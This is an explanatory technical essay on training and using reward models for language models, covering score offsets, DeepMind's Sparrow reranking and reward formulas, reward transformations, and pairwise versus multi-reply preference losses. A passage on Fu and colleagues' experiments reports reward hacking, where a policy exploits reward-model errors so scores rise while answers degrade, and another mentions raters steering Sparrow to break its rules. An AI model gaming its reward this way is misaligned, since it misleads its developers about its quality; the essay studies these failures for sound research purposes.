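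*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for data in which raters say how much better one reply is than another, on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The reward model learns thresholds that divide the score gap into these levels, so a gap between two of the thresholds might count as "slightly better". If the model assigns every training pair to the correct level, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. This proof covers losses with thresholds, while the simpler argument about doubling covers the ordinary pairwise loss.

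Their remedy is to penalize the squares of the thresholds. The thresholds and gaps share a unit, so keeping the thresholds small also prevents the whole scale from expanding. Without the penalty, the thresholds in their experiments kept growing, as the theorem predicts. Sparrow's preference model has no thresholds, so it can't use this remedy directly.

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how badly a reward model can misjudge a pair. They trained one version of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B with the ordinary pairwise loss and another with thresholds, and tested both on RewardBench. The ordinary model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 3.8 in the wrong direction and gaps of about 20 in the worst cases. As log-odds, a gap of 3.8 means 98% confidence in the wrong reply, and 20 means odds of nearly 500 million to 1, which no group of raters could justify.

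The model with thresholds made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 and none above 2.5. The drop in errors is a real improvement in ranking, but the smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the penalty on the thresholds may have compressed the whole scale, including the gaps for correct predictions. Training also lasted eight epochs, which gives a pairwise model much more opportunity to become overconfident than Sparrow's single epoch does. The experiment is still a useful warning about how large gaps can get, and centering each pair would not have changed any of them.

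Centering shifts all of a reward model's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the model ranks replies. Two models can therefore still disagree on the ranking after centering. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different replies as the best of 16 more than half the time.

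### Tests of the centering penalty

In the most direct test, the penalty made a reward model worse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 preference pairs to score replies about images as well as text. They used the same penalty, the squared sum of the two scores, and varied its weight from 0 to 0.1. Performance on several measures declined as the weight increased, so they left the penalty out of the final model.

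A weight of 0.1 is quite strong. If two scores sum to 5, the penalty's gradient on each score is 1, which is the upper limit for the choice loss's gradient. We would also expect the decline if the two losses interfere through shared weights. If each score could be set independently, the penalty couldn't have changed which reply scored higher.

The benchmarks could not have shown any benefit from removing offsets, though. They measure whether the reward model scores the better of two replies to the same prompt higher, and an offset doesn't affect that. The experiment shows that the penalty can reduce ranking accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether a centered model is more useful for reinforcement learning or for combining several reward models, which are the main reasons to center one.

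Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about a related penalty, which pulls the sum of the scores toward zero over a whole training batch instead of over each pair. Compared with the ordinary pairwise loss, it raised accuracy by more than 5% on the complex tasks in RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes bad replies written in an attractive style. When they used their 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a chatbot, its replies became 40% shorter and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7%.

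A reward model computes its scores from embeddings, and it can widen the gap between two scores by making the embeddings longer without changing their direction. Hong and colleagues found that training with the pairwise loss makes the lengths vary too much, and they argue that this variation is the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar prompts and replies. Their method did better than the alternatives on new prompts, on replies from new models, and on both together.

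It is less clear why a penalty on the batch's sum would keep embeddings from growing. Hong and colleagues say that it restrains extreme scores. But the derivative of a squared average is the same with respect to every score in the batch, whether the score is 0.1 or 20, and a batch with scores of 20 and −20 has no penalty. The paper gives a gradient that grows with the individual score, which doesn't follow from its formula. The restraint, if real, probably comes through the shared weights, since very long embeddings would make it hard to keep the sum near zero in every random batch.

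The difference between a pair and a batch may also help to explain the conflicting results. Let S be the sum of the two scores in a pair. If a batch contains n pairs drawn at random, the expected square of its average score is

(mean of S)²/4 + (variance of S)/(4n)

With 64 pairs in the batch, the penalty on variation between pairs is only a sixty-fourth as strong as the penalty on the overall mean. An excellent reply can therefore have a high score even when its rival is also excellent, provided that other pairs balance the two. The penalty on each pair pulls both scores down. The batch version interferes less with the ranking, but is much weaker at removing the separate offsets of different contexts. The two experiments also differ in their data, models and benchmarks, so testing this explanation would require a direct comparison of the two penalties on the same data.

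## Using the scores: reranking and reinforcement learning

Adding the same offset to the score of every reply in a context doesn't affect comparisons between those replies. The offset can matter when a program combines a score with another quantity, such as the probability that a reply follows the rules, or checks the score against a fixed threshold. Sparrow uses its scores in all three ways.

### Where the offset cancels

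The simplest use of the scores is to generate several replies and show the user the one with the highest score. Adding 10 to the scores of all four egg replies would still leave A with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning is less straightforward, because the language model learns from many contexts at once. Its usual objective is the average score minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's reply probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. For one context, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, and π₀(y) the original model's probability. The objective is the average, over replies drawn from π, of

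r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The best possible π has an exact formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model. The derivation has four steps:

1. Define π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all possible replies.
2. Rearrange this to get r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z.
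3. Substitute this expression for r(y) in the objective, which becomes λ ln Z minus λ times the KL divergence between π and π*.
4. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Adding a constant C to every score in a context doesn't change π*. Each exponential is multiplied by exp(C/λ), and so is Z, so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the context. Equivalent functions predict the same choices by raters and lead to the same ideal model. For example, if the original model gives a full answer and a terse one equally often, their scores are 1 and 0, and λ is 0.5, then the ideal model gives the full answer exp(2), or about 7.4, times as often as the terse one. Scores of 101 and 100 would produce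 the same ratio.

The proof covers only the ideal result. Real training estimates each update from a sample of replies, and a large offset in the scores makes these estimates noisier. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of the full answer against the terse one, and each has a probability of 50%. Without the KL penalty, a basic policy-gradient method changes the parameter in proportion to 0.5 times the score when it samples the full answer, and −0.5 times the score when it samples the terse one. Scores of 1 and 0 give changes of 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Scores of 101 and 100 give changes of 50.5 and −50, which also average 0.25, but a single sample is about 200 times as noisy. Subtracting 100.5, the average score in this context, makes both changes exactly 0.25.

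Developers usually train a value function, a network that learns to predict the reward in each context, and subtract its prediction from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues warn that a value function can be hard to train.

### Sparrow's reranking formula

Sparrow can generate eight candidates for each turn. It writes four replies without evidence. It also writes two search queries, retrieves two results for each, and writes one reply for each result. Glaese and colleagues rank the candidates by

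logistic(r − r̄) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the score from the preference reward model trained on all the comparisons, and r̄ is the average score on held-out data. Each q is the rule reward model's estimate of the probability that Sparrow followed one rule. The logistic term is the predicted chance that the reply beats one with an average score, and the other term is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

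Suppose reply A scores 2 points above reply B, but its rule term is 0.9 and B's is 1.0. The winner depends on the offset:

| Scores relative to r̄ | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2, B = 0 | 0.881 × 0.9 = 0.793 | 0.500 × 1.0 = 0.500 | A |
| A = 6, B = 4 | 0.998 × 0.9 = 0.898 | 0.982 × 1.0 = 0.982 | B |
| A = −2, B = −4 | 0.119 × 0.9 = 0.107 | 0.018 × 1.0 = 0.018 | A |

The logistic function is almost flat at high scores, so a gap of 2 points barely changes the chance of winning there, and the rules determine the result. At low scores, the same gap multiplies the chance of winning by more than six, so preference has the larger effect. In this example, the winner changes when the offset reaches about 2.

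Subtracting r̄ removes only the offset shared by all contexts, so if a context's scores are all 4 points too high, they stay that way unless the centering penalty has shrunk the excess. If both replies really were much better than average, it would make sense to pick the one that follows the rules more closely, but we can't tell from raters' choices whether they were.

The geometric mean also weakens the rules. If it covers all 23 of Sparrow's rules, a reply with a 10% chance of following one rule that is certain to follow the others gets a rule term of 0.905. Reply A in the example could therefore be about 90% likely to break a rule and still win at the centered scores. Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would reduce A's total to about 0.09, and B would win easily.

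### The reward in reinforcement learning

Reranking makes every reply more expensive because the system has to generate and score eight candidates. Reinforcement learning is expensive during training but adds no cost afterwards, and DeepMind used both. During this training, Sparrow writes the user's lines and the search queries as well as its own replies, and each statement receives a separate reward. The reward for one of its replies is

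normalised preference score + average normalised rule score − length penalty − format penalty

The length penalty subtracts a small amount for every token, and the format penalty subtracts a large amount for statements that don't follow the dialogue format. DeepMind scored Sparrow's replies with both preference reward models, but the printed formula has only one preference term and doesn't show how they were combined. It scored search queries with only the preference model trained on all the comparisons, and user lines with only the one trained without evidence. User lines got no reward for following rules.

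The preference scores have no fixed range, while the rule probabilities lie between 0 and 1. To put them on a similar scale, DeepMind subtracts a running mean from each kind of score and divides by a running standard deviation. The running mean, like r̄, removes only a shared offset, so if the preference model scored every reply about cooking too high and every reply about tax too low, those offsets would remain in the rewards.

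Sparrow's value function can remove most of the remaining offset between contexts. It predicts the final reward at each token of an unfinished reply, so it can learn to predict high rewards for cooking conversations and low ones for tax conversations. Training then depends on the difference between a reply's reward and that prediction. Adding the rule scores to the preference score causes no new problem, because the offset still cancels when two replies to the same context are compared. It doesn't cancel in Sparrow's reranking formula, which passes the preference score through a logistic function before combining it with the rule scores.

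The offsets can still affect the reward through the standard deviation. Suppose replies to the same context have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the offsets of different contexts have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is then √10, or about 3.2, so normalisation shrinks a 1-point gap between two replies to 0.32. Without the offsets, the gap would stay at 1. The rule scores are normalised separately and don't shrink, so the offsets reduce the weight of preference relative to the rules. The value function can't correct this because it only subtracts from the reward.

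As in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, normalisation also changes the unit of the scores. If replies become more alike during training, the running standard deviation falls and a given gap in score produces a larger gap in reward, while the weight on the KL penalty stays at 0.2. Taken at face value, the formula for the ideal model implies that if a reply's normalised reward is 1 higher than its rival's, its odds over that rival are multiplied by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, so a small difference in score could have a large effect.

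Sparrow is also trained on conversations with itself. After it generates a valid statement whose reward passes a minimum threshold, the training program saves the extended dialogue as a context for later turns, up to 12 statements. The threshold is absolute, so the offset of a single context matters. If scores about tax are all 3 points too low, good replies may fail, and Sparrow gets less training in continuing conversations about tax. If scores about cooking are 3 points too high, poor replies pass and become part of later contexts. The value function doesn't correct this because the program checks the reward directly. DeepMind didn't publish the threshold, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

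### How well Sparrow performed

Glaese and colleagues measured preference by showing raters three replies, one from the model under test and two from baselines, which were prompted versions of Chinchilla. One baseline always searched the web, and the other never did. With only one of them, raters might have started habitually picking replies with evidence or replies without it. A model no better than the baselines would win about a third of the time. The conversations began from 200 user questions, half from ELI5 and half from dialogues in which people had asked Sparrow factual questions.

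Choosing among more candidates improved the preference rate for all three kinds of model: prompted Chinchilla, a version fine-tuned to imitate good replies, and the version trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning combined with reranking of eight candidates gave the best results overall. Glaese and colleagues plot the preference rates without listing them, but they do give exact figures for how often raters found an answer with evidence both plausible and supported:

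| Model | Without reranking of eight | With reranking of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, choosing when to search | 70% | 71% |
| Imitation of good replies | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 4 percentage points. Reranking clearly helped the two fine-tuned models, while the difference for prompted Chinchilla could easily be due to chance. In a separate test on single questions, raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time, even though Sparrow chose from only 4 candidates and GopherCite from 16.

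DeepMind measured rule violations by asking raters to steer a conversation toward getting the model to break one particular rule. Sparrow with reranking broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. It improved on most rules but not on those against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. One possible reason is that Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a rule-breaking answer. Another is that DeepMind had collected less data for some rules to protect the raters' well-being.

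A further experiment varied the reward, with evidence and reranking turned off. Training on preference scores alone led raters to choose the model's replies much more often, but it increased rule violations. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and so did adding hostile questions from people and language models to the training contexts. Combining the two changes gave the lowest violation rate, and raters still preferred the model to prompted Chinchilla by a wide margin. Many of the people who supplied preference data had never done the rule-rating task and may have picked replies that broke rules without realising it, so a high preference score is weak evidence that a reply is safe.

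Reinforcement learning also made Sparrow less likely to answer "I don't know" when a question didn't contain enough information. On such questions in BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, accuracy fell from 87% for prompted Chinchilla to 65% after reinforcement learning, largely because of this change.

These results are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't isolate the effect of the softmax preference loss. The main models combined preference scores with rule scores, web searches and new training contexts. DeepMind didn't report results for an otherwise identical Sparrow trained with a pairwise loss or without the centering penalty, so the separate effects of the softmax loss and the penalty are unknown.

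### Transforming the scores before training

Sparrow's reward rises in proportion to the preference score, however high the score already is. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain why this can be a mistake in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Suppose one reply beats a decent reference reply 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their scores differ by 2.3, and with λ at 1 the ideal model raises the better reply's probability relative to the other's about tenfold. A user would hardly notice the improvement, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

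They replace the score with

ln logistic(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference reply to the same prompt. This is the logarithm of the predicted chance of beating the reference. In the example, the better reply now becomes only 1.01 times more likely. Far below the reference, the transformed score rises almost as fast as the original one, so training concentrates on improving poor replies.

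A non-linear transformation makes the offset matter again, but subtracting r_ref from a reply's score before the transformation removes the offset, because both scores contain it. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues generated 64 replies to each prompt and set r_ref to an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used the scores of refusals such as "I can't answer that". Without the transformation, subtracting r_ref would not change the ideal model, because r_ref is the same for every reply to a prompt.

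The transformation also changes the result of adding two scores. Suppose one reply beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one measure and 99% on the other. Their log-odds have the same sum, so adding ordinary scores ranks them equally. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced reply and 0.45 for the other. Sparrow's reranking formula works similarly, since its logarithm is ln logistic(r − r̄) plus the average logarithm of the rule probabilities. Its reinforcement-learning reward doesn't, so a very high preference score can compensate for a broken rule.

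In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed scores gave better combined helpfulness and harmlessness at every strength of the KL penalty. Other language models judged the responses, so the results don't directly measure what people would prefer.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and use logistic(r − r_ref) as the reward. This reward is the predicted probability of beating the reference, so it can't exceed 1. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with several versions of the reward and compared each result with the model before reinforcement learning. Another language model judged the answers, and the win rates adjust for length:

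| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic of centered score | 70.8% | 1,207 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-logistic of centered score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model's answers had an average length of 899. With both the original score and the kind of normalisation that Sparrow uses, the reward-model score kept rising while the quality of the answers collapsed. This is reward hacking, in which training exploits the reward model's mistakes. This result doesn't mean that Sparrow's normalisation always fails, because Sparrow also used a length penalty and rule scores, and raters preferred its trained model. Fu and colleagues also found that increasing the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the hacking, so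 part of the difference between rewards may come from their size relative to that penalty. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is linear, like normalisation by the standard deviation, but it makes the rewards smaller, which has much the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty.

The logistic reward helped less with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt and needs no value function. Fu and colleagues think this supports their explanation that very large rewards are hard for a value function to predict. Comparing replies to the same prompt also directly removes the context's offset.

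A bounded reward can also help overcome the original model's habits. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a model that writes a politically slanted reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If the slanted reply scores 1, the neutral one scores 2 and λ is 1, the ideal model still writes the slanted reply 77% of the time. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, this falls to 31%. The researchers prove that the best reward between 0 and a fixed maximum gives the maximum to replies above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold differs between prompts and equals the average original score of the resulting model's replies. In practice, they smooth the step with a logistic function.

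They tested this method only by steering fixed models during generation, without reinforcement learning. On average, GPT-4 rated the replies steered with this method at least as good as those steered with the unshaped scores 67% of the time. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good systems would also score above 50%. Scaling by the mean and standard deviation did badly here too, and in one setting its average reward was 2.65, below the unsteered model's 2.95.

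The logistic reward uses the Elo scale directly to convert a score gap back into a probability of winning, so the scores must be in the right unit and have a suitable zero. If training has doubled every score gap, a reply with a true 75% chance of beating the reference gets a reward of 0.90, which leaves less reward to gain from improving it. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the predicted probabilities matched the measured win rates well until reward hacking began.

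## One choice among several compared with pairwise training

Sparrow's loss can handle a choice among several replies, while most reward models learn from pairs. With only two replies, the softmax preference loss and the pairwise loss are the same. If a rater prefers reply b to reply l, the softmax loss is

−r_b + ln(exp(r_b) + exp(r_l)) = ln(1 + exp(−(r_b − r_l)))

The right-hand side is the pairwise loss, which is the negative log of the logistic function of the score difference. The two losses differ only when raters see three or more replies. In that case, a developer can train on the whole choice, split it into pairs, or ask raters for a full ranking.

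### Three losses for the same four replies

In the egg example, the four replies have scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.3, and the rater picks A. The softmax loss compares A with the other three replies at once. Pairwise training splits the choice into three pairs, A against B, A against C and A against D, and adds up their losses. If the rater also ranks the other replies in the order B, C, D, the Plackett-Luce loss adds two more softmax terms, one for choosing B from the remaining three and one for choosing C over D.

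| Reply | Gradient, softmax over four | Gradient, winner against each loser | Gradient, full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.430 | −0.568 | −0.430 |
| B | 0.256 | 0.310 | −0.148 |
| C | 0.127 | 0.182 | 0.154 |
| D | 0.047 | 0.076 | 0.425 |

The upward push on A's score is about a third larger from the three pairs than from the softmax, mostly because of a difference in scale. If all four scores were equal, the softmax gradient would be −0.75 for the winner and 0.25 for each loser, and the pairs would give exactly twice as much, −1.5 and 0.5. With K equally scored replies, the factor is K/2, and a smaller step size would cancel it.

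Splitting the choice into pairs also divides the downward push slightly differently. B receives 55% of it instead of 60%, and D receives 13% instead of 11%. In the softmax, a strong rival like B takes up probability that D would otherwise have, but the pair of A and D leaves B out. The pairs therefore put slightly more of the push on replies that had little chance of winning.

The full ranking raises B's score even though B lost to A, because B also beat C and D. It lowers D's score nine times as strongly as the softmax does, because D lost at every stage.

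The factor of K/2 matters when a dataset mixes comparisons of different sizes, as Sparrow's does. A smaller step size can't correct for it, because the factor is 1 for a two-reply comparison and 2 for a four-reply one. Multiplying each comparison's pairwise losses by 2/K would cancel the factor, at least for replies with similar scores.

### Why splitting a choice finds the right scores

Splitting each choice into pairs does not bias the scores if raters choose according to the softmax probabilities, even though the pair of A and B enters the training data only when one of them wins. Suppose 1,000 raters judge the egg replies and their choices match those probabilities exactly, with 570 votes for A, 256 for B, 127 for C and 47 for D. The pair of A and B then appears 826 times, and A wins 570 of them, or 69%. This matches the logistic function of their score gap, 0.8. C wins 127 of its 174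 pairs with D, or 73%, which matches the logistic function of their gap, 1.0.

This works for any pair of replies i and j. Given that one of the two won the comparison, the probability that it was i is

p_i / (p_i + p_j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

The other replies affect p_i and p_j only through the softmax's denominator, which cancels in their ratio. Each pairwise loss is therefore a valid likelihood for the pairs it is trained on, and its average gradient is zero at the true scores. The three pairs from one comparison are not independent, because they share a winner, but the average of their summed gradients still equals the sum of their averages, so the average total gradient is also zero at the true scores.

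In this example, the softmax and pairwise losses would give identical scores, since setting each score to the logarithm of the reply's vote count minimises both. The scores can differ when the same parameters have to fit many different comparisons, as in a reward model, because the two losses weight the comparisons differently. With enough data, both should approach the same scores if the softmax model is correct. If the odds between A and B depend on the other replies on the screen, pairs taken from a larger choice won't match what raters would choose when shown A and B alone.

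### Which pairs are safe to keep

Statisticians call this kind of splitting rank-breaking. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) treats the pairs as Bradley-Terry results but notes that this ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

Some ways of choosing pairs are inconsistent, meaning the estimates stay wrong however much data is collected. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) reports a condition for consistency that Azari Soufiani and colleagues had proved for the Plackett-Luce model. If the training data pair an item with anything ranked below it, they must pair it with everything ranked below it and weight all these pairs equally. The three winner-loser pairs from a choice among four satisfy this condition, as do the six pairs from a full ranking of four.

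In a small example, three replies have exponentiated scores of 3, 1 and 1. The true odds of the strong reply being preferred to a given weak one are therefore 3 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Raters rank all three, and the developer keeps one pair from each ranking.

- If the developer keeps the winner and the runner-up, the strong reply beats a given weak one with probability 3/5 × 1/2, or 0.30, and loses to it with probability 1/5 × 3/4, or 0.15. The odds in the training data are 2 to 1, and the fitted gap is 0.69.
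- If the developer keeps the best and the worst, the strong reply wins with probability 3/5 × 1/2, or 0.30, and loses with probability 1/5 × 1/4, or 0.05. The odds are 6 to 1, and the fitted gap is 1.79.

One dataset understates the gap by more than a third and the other overstates it by almost two thirds, even though every pair in both records a real judgement. The difference between the best and worst replies is usually clear, and keeping only that pair preserves the order of the replies here, but the scores can no longer be read as Elo ratings. Pairing the winner with a randomly chosen loser is safe because every loser has the same weight on average.

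Rank-breaking exists mainly to save computation. Khetan and Oh give the example of people who report only which item is in p-th place. The exact likelihood then involves a sum that grows with (p − 1)!, which is 362,880 for tenth place. When people choose the best reply instead, the exact likelihood is a single softmax, which is easy to compute. Splitting a choice among four replies into three pairs doesn't save computation, because the network still has to score all four replies. If the pairs are scattered through the training data, it has to process six texts instead of four.

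### How much information a choice contains

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine unknown quantities such as scores. It equals the average squared gradient of the loss at the true scores, and doubling it divides the typical error by √2.

For a softmax choice, the gradient for reply i is p_i − 1 if the reply wins, which happens with probability p_i, and p_i otherwise. The average square is

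p_i(1 − p_i)² + (1 − p_i)p_i² = p_i(1 − p_i)

Adding this up over all the replies gives the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. When all K replies have equal scores, each probability is 1/K and the trace is 1 − 1/K. The trace is therefore 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for a choice of the best of four, and it cannot exceed 1 for any choice of a single winner.

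A full ranking adds the information from each stage. With four replies this is 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.92.

| Replies shown | Best reply only | Winner-loser pairs, counted as independent | Full ranking | All pairs, counted as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.92 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 18.00 |

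Counting the three pairs from a four-way choice as independent would overstate the information in the choice by a factor of two and make error margins too small by a factor of √2. Sparrow's 32,405 four-reply comparisons produced 97,215 triples, but by this calculation the raters' choices contained about as much information as 48,600 separate pairs.

These totals cover the scores of particular replies, but a reward model needs to learn weights that apply to many replies. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the information a choice gives about one weight is the variance of its feature among the K replies shown, weighted by their softmax probabilities. When the scores are equal and the replies are random samples, this variance averages 1 − 1/K times the feature's variance among all possible replies, so a choice among four again gives 1.5 times as much information as a choice between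 two.

With unequal scores, the advantage can be larger. The four egg replies give 0.59, while their six possible pairs average 0.33, so the four-way choice is worth 1.8 random pairs. Some pairs provide little information because they are very one-sided. A nearly always beats D, for example, so that pair gives only 0.14. Equal scores are still a reasonable approximation for replies sampled from one model, and Ziegler and colleagues note that similar outputs played a large role in their training.

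### Information per minute of reading

A rater has to read the context before judging any replies, and choosing among more replies spreads that cost. Suppose the context takes c times as long to read as one reply, and comparing the replies takes no further time. The information per unit of reading time is

(1 − 1/K) / (c + K)

The best number of replies, K, is two if c is below 1, three if c is between 1 and 5, four if it is between 5 and 11, and five if it is between 11 and 19.

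Ziegler and colleagues give the example of summarizing a 1,000-word article in 100 words, so c is 10. Four summaries then provide 29% more information per minute than two. Their book passages had 32 to 64 tokens and the continuations 24, which makes c about 2. Here three continuations would have been slightly better than four, and four would have been no better than two. Showing four options was therefore sensible for summaries but made little difference for short passages. In dialogues, c varies a lot because a short reply may follow a long conversation.

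The calculation overstates the benefit of large comparisons if people judge less carefully when they have to remember more replies. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small K for this reason and cite advice from Saaty and Ozdemir to ask people about no more than seven options.

Ranking four replies takes longer than choosing the best because the rater must also order the other three. A full ranking provides about 2.6 times as much information, so it is worth doing unless it takes more than 2.6 times as long. That seems unlikely when the context is long, but a rater may have little basis for ordering two poor replies.

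A robotics experiment gives some support to rankings. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared ranking the options with choosing the best one on a driving task and a spacecraft-landing task, with 25 questions per run and either three or five options per question. Learning from rankings worked significantly better with both three and five options, and ranking three options did as well as choosing the best of five. The information calculation, which assumes equal scores, gives 1.17 for ranking three and 0.80 for choosing the best of five, so by that measure ranking three should have done better.

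Developers can also get more from each judgement by choosing the replies carefully. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice as sampling several replies to a prompt and selecting two at random for labeling. If both are excellent and have nearly the same embedding, the rater's choice reveals almost nothing about the reward model's weights. The paper's method uses the embeddings to select a set of pairs that differ in informative ways before labeling. Scheid and colleagues prove that the method is close to optimal in the worst case, but their proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a real reward model, the features change during training.

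### Splitting full rankings

Zhu and colleagues analysed two ways of training on full rankings of K replies. One minimises the Plackett-Luce loss for the whole ranking. The other splits the ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and minimises the sum of the pairwise losses. They proved that both methods approach the true weights, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rankings.

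With large amounts of data, the Plackett-Luce loss has lower variance than the loss that splits each ranking into pairs, because it is the exact likelihood of the rankings, while the split loss ignores the dependence between pairs. The guarantee for the Plackett-Luce loss includes an extra factor of K², which seems to favour splitting, but Zhu and colleagues think this factor probably comes from a loose proof.

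Their theorem gives formulas for both variances, which are easy to compare when the scores are equal. Let H_K be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

1. In the split loss, a reply's gradient is (K − 1)/2 minus the number of replies it beat. The variance of this gradient is K(K + 1)/12 in every direction that changes the score differences.
2. The curvature of the split loss in those directions is K/4. The variance of the estimate is the gradient's variance divided by the curvature squared, or 4(K + 1)/(3K).
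3. For the Plackett-Luce loss, the variance is the inverse of the Fisher information in each of the K − 1 directions, or (K − 1)/(K − H_K).

With two replies, the variances are equal. Splitting increases the variance by about 6% with four replies and 14% with nine, and the increase approaches a third as the number of replies grows. A developer who splits rankings of nine replies would therefore need about 14% more rankings to reach the same precision, which is a modest increase.

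Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation, drawing the replies' features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution. They used rankings of four and nine replies and between 10 and 500 samples. Both methods' errors fell as the number of samples grew. The Plackett-Luce loss had smaller errors, and the gap was larger with nine replies than with four. They plot the errors but don't list them, so the exact gap is hard to state. The simulated scores also differed from one another, so the 6% and 14% need not apply to them.

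These results assume complete rankings, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model. They don't show that Sparrow would gain precision by not splitting its choices into pairs. When a rater picks only the winner and the scores are equal, the gradient from the pairs is always K/2 times the softmax gradient, so splitting comparisons of the same size doesn't increase the variance.

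*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises a result by Lee, Yi and Oh that longer rankings can make Plackett-Luce training more sample-efficient if the analysis uses suitably informative observations. But they also found that a method based on splitting could run faster and perform better in experiments on the same rankings. The lower variance of the exact likelihood is a result for large samples from a correct model, so it doesn't guarantee better results in practice.

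The same review describes work by Xu and Kankanhalli on nearly certain preferences. A small change in one can greatly change the model's predictions for other comparisons, because score gaps grow quickly as a probability approaches 1. This affects both Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, although Xu and Kankanhalli prove that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive.

### How OpenAI's comparison formats changed

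In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a robot by having people compare two video clips at a time. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose the best of four texts. Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs in 2020 for OpenAI's next work on summarization.

In 2022, InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on all the pairs from each ranking. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because each reply in a ranking of nine contributed to eight separate updates.

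The researchers solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also saves computation. The network scores each of the nine replies once and the program reuses those scores in all 36 pairs, whereas scoring each pair separately would require 72 scores. The softmax preference loss has the same advantage automatically, since every reply appears once in each comparison.

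Starling, a chatbot that Berkeley researchers released in 2023, used the alternative that Zhu and colleagues had analysed. Its developers, including Zhu and Jiao, trained a reward model with the Plackett-Luce loss on rankings of seven replies. GPT-4 ranked the replies, so the limits of human memory didn't apply.

### Pairwise training today

Pairs remain the standard format for preference data. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls Bradley-Terry the default objective for training reward models on pairwise data. Plackett-Luce is also still used, and *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes both models as pervasive in the later stages of language model training.

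In much recent work, raters still compare only two replies, but they also say how strongly they prefer one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used such data to compare the pairwise loss with regression, which trains a reward model to predict the scores raters give individual replies. Earlier comparisons had been difficult because public datasets had either scores or preferences collected for the purpose, but not both. Annotators first scored each of two replies on qualities such as helpfulness, then gave their preference on a six-point scale that ran from one reply being "much better" to the other being "much better". They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither reply was valid.

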